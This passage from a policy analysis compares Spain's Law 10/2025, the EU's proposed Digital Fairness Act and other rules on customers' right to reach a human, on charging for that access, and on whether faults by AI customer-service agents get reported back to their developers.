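Spain's Law 10/2025 is closer to AB 1609, because it covers customer service in general. It applies to large companies and to providers of basic services such as energy, transport and telecoms. These companies can't make automated systems the only way to get help, and must let customers speak to a person at no extra charge. They should answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average. The law passed in December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt.

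A three-minute limit leaves much less room for a slow basic queue than California's 15-minute limit. If premium callers get an immediate answer and basic callers wait three minutes, few people will upgrade just to avoid the wait. A company could still distinguish its plans by connecting premium callers to employees who can do more for them. The law requires companies to train their staff and to resolve complaints within a fixed period, but a company can resolve a complaint by promptly refusing it.

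Spain also requires companies to measure the quality of their customer service and have it audited. An audit could reveal long queues or unresolved complaints, but the developer of an AI model wouldn't necessarily learn from it that the model confuses two bookings under the same name.

### Does the Digital Fairness Act include a right to a person?

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on November 11, 2026, appears to include a right to human contact. Elisabeth Grossmann, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, welcomed the planned right that day in a statement from her party, the SPÖ (2026). The headline of Bergt's report, *EU-Kommission stellt Digitalgesetz vor* (2026), also mentions more human service. The Commission's 2025 consultation had already covered problems with customer service chatbots, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025).

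Grossmann's example is a passenger who wants compensation for a cancelled flight, gets stuck with a chatbot and eventually gives up. This fits the redress motive. But her statement doesn't cover whether companies could charge for the contact, whether the human who answers would have to be able to pay the claim, or whether anyone would have to report the fault.

The right would go beyond current EU consumer law, which requires online sellers to let consumers contact them quickly and communicate efficiently. The Court of Justice has accepted that a chatbot can sometimes meet this requirement, according to *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?*, a guide by the vendor Unless.

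Enforcement could be much tougher than in California. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for certain widespread infringements, or up to $600 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover. The package combines a regulation with a directive that amends existing consumer law, and whether the fines would apply to violations of the right to a person depends on which of the two contains that right.

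None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text, and the regulation would not apply until 12 months after it entered into force. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) also questions whether the proposal would protect consumers well where AI agents are concerned.

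### Price, authority and reporting

The table compares the rules already on the books. For the AI Act, it describes the postponed duties for high-risk systems.

| Rule | May a company charge for access? | Must the person have authority to fix the problem? | Must the company report anything onward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1609 | The law doesn't say, and it leaves out free plans | No | No |
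| GDPR, Article 22 | Normally no | Yes, according to official guidance | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | No | The platform must reverse wrong decisions | Yes, public figures on complaints and reversals |
| Directive on financial services | Not for explanations before the contract | No | No |
| AI Act | It creates no right of access for customers | Yes | Yes, serious incidents to the developer and authorities |
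| Spain's Law 10/2025 | No | Staff need training, but not explicit authority | Audits of service quality |

These rules more often restrict what companies can charge for than require them to report faults. Only the AI Act makes the deployer tell the developer what went wrong, and only for high-risk systems. A complaint about a wrong hotel cancellation could therefore reach an employee within 15 minutes in California, or three minutes in Spain, and the developer might still never hear of it.

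A reporting duty would cost much less than staffing a phone line. A large deployer could send the developer a monthly count of the agent errors its employees had corrected, with a short description of each type. But companies might classify fewer cases as errors to keep the count low, and the reports would still leave out errors on plans without human help unless customers could report them some other way.
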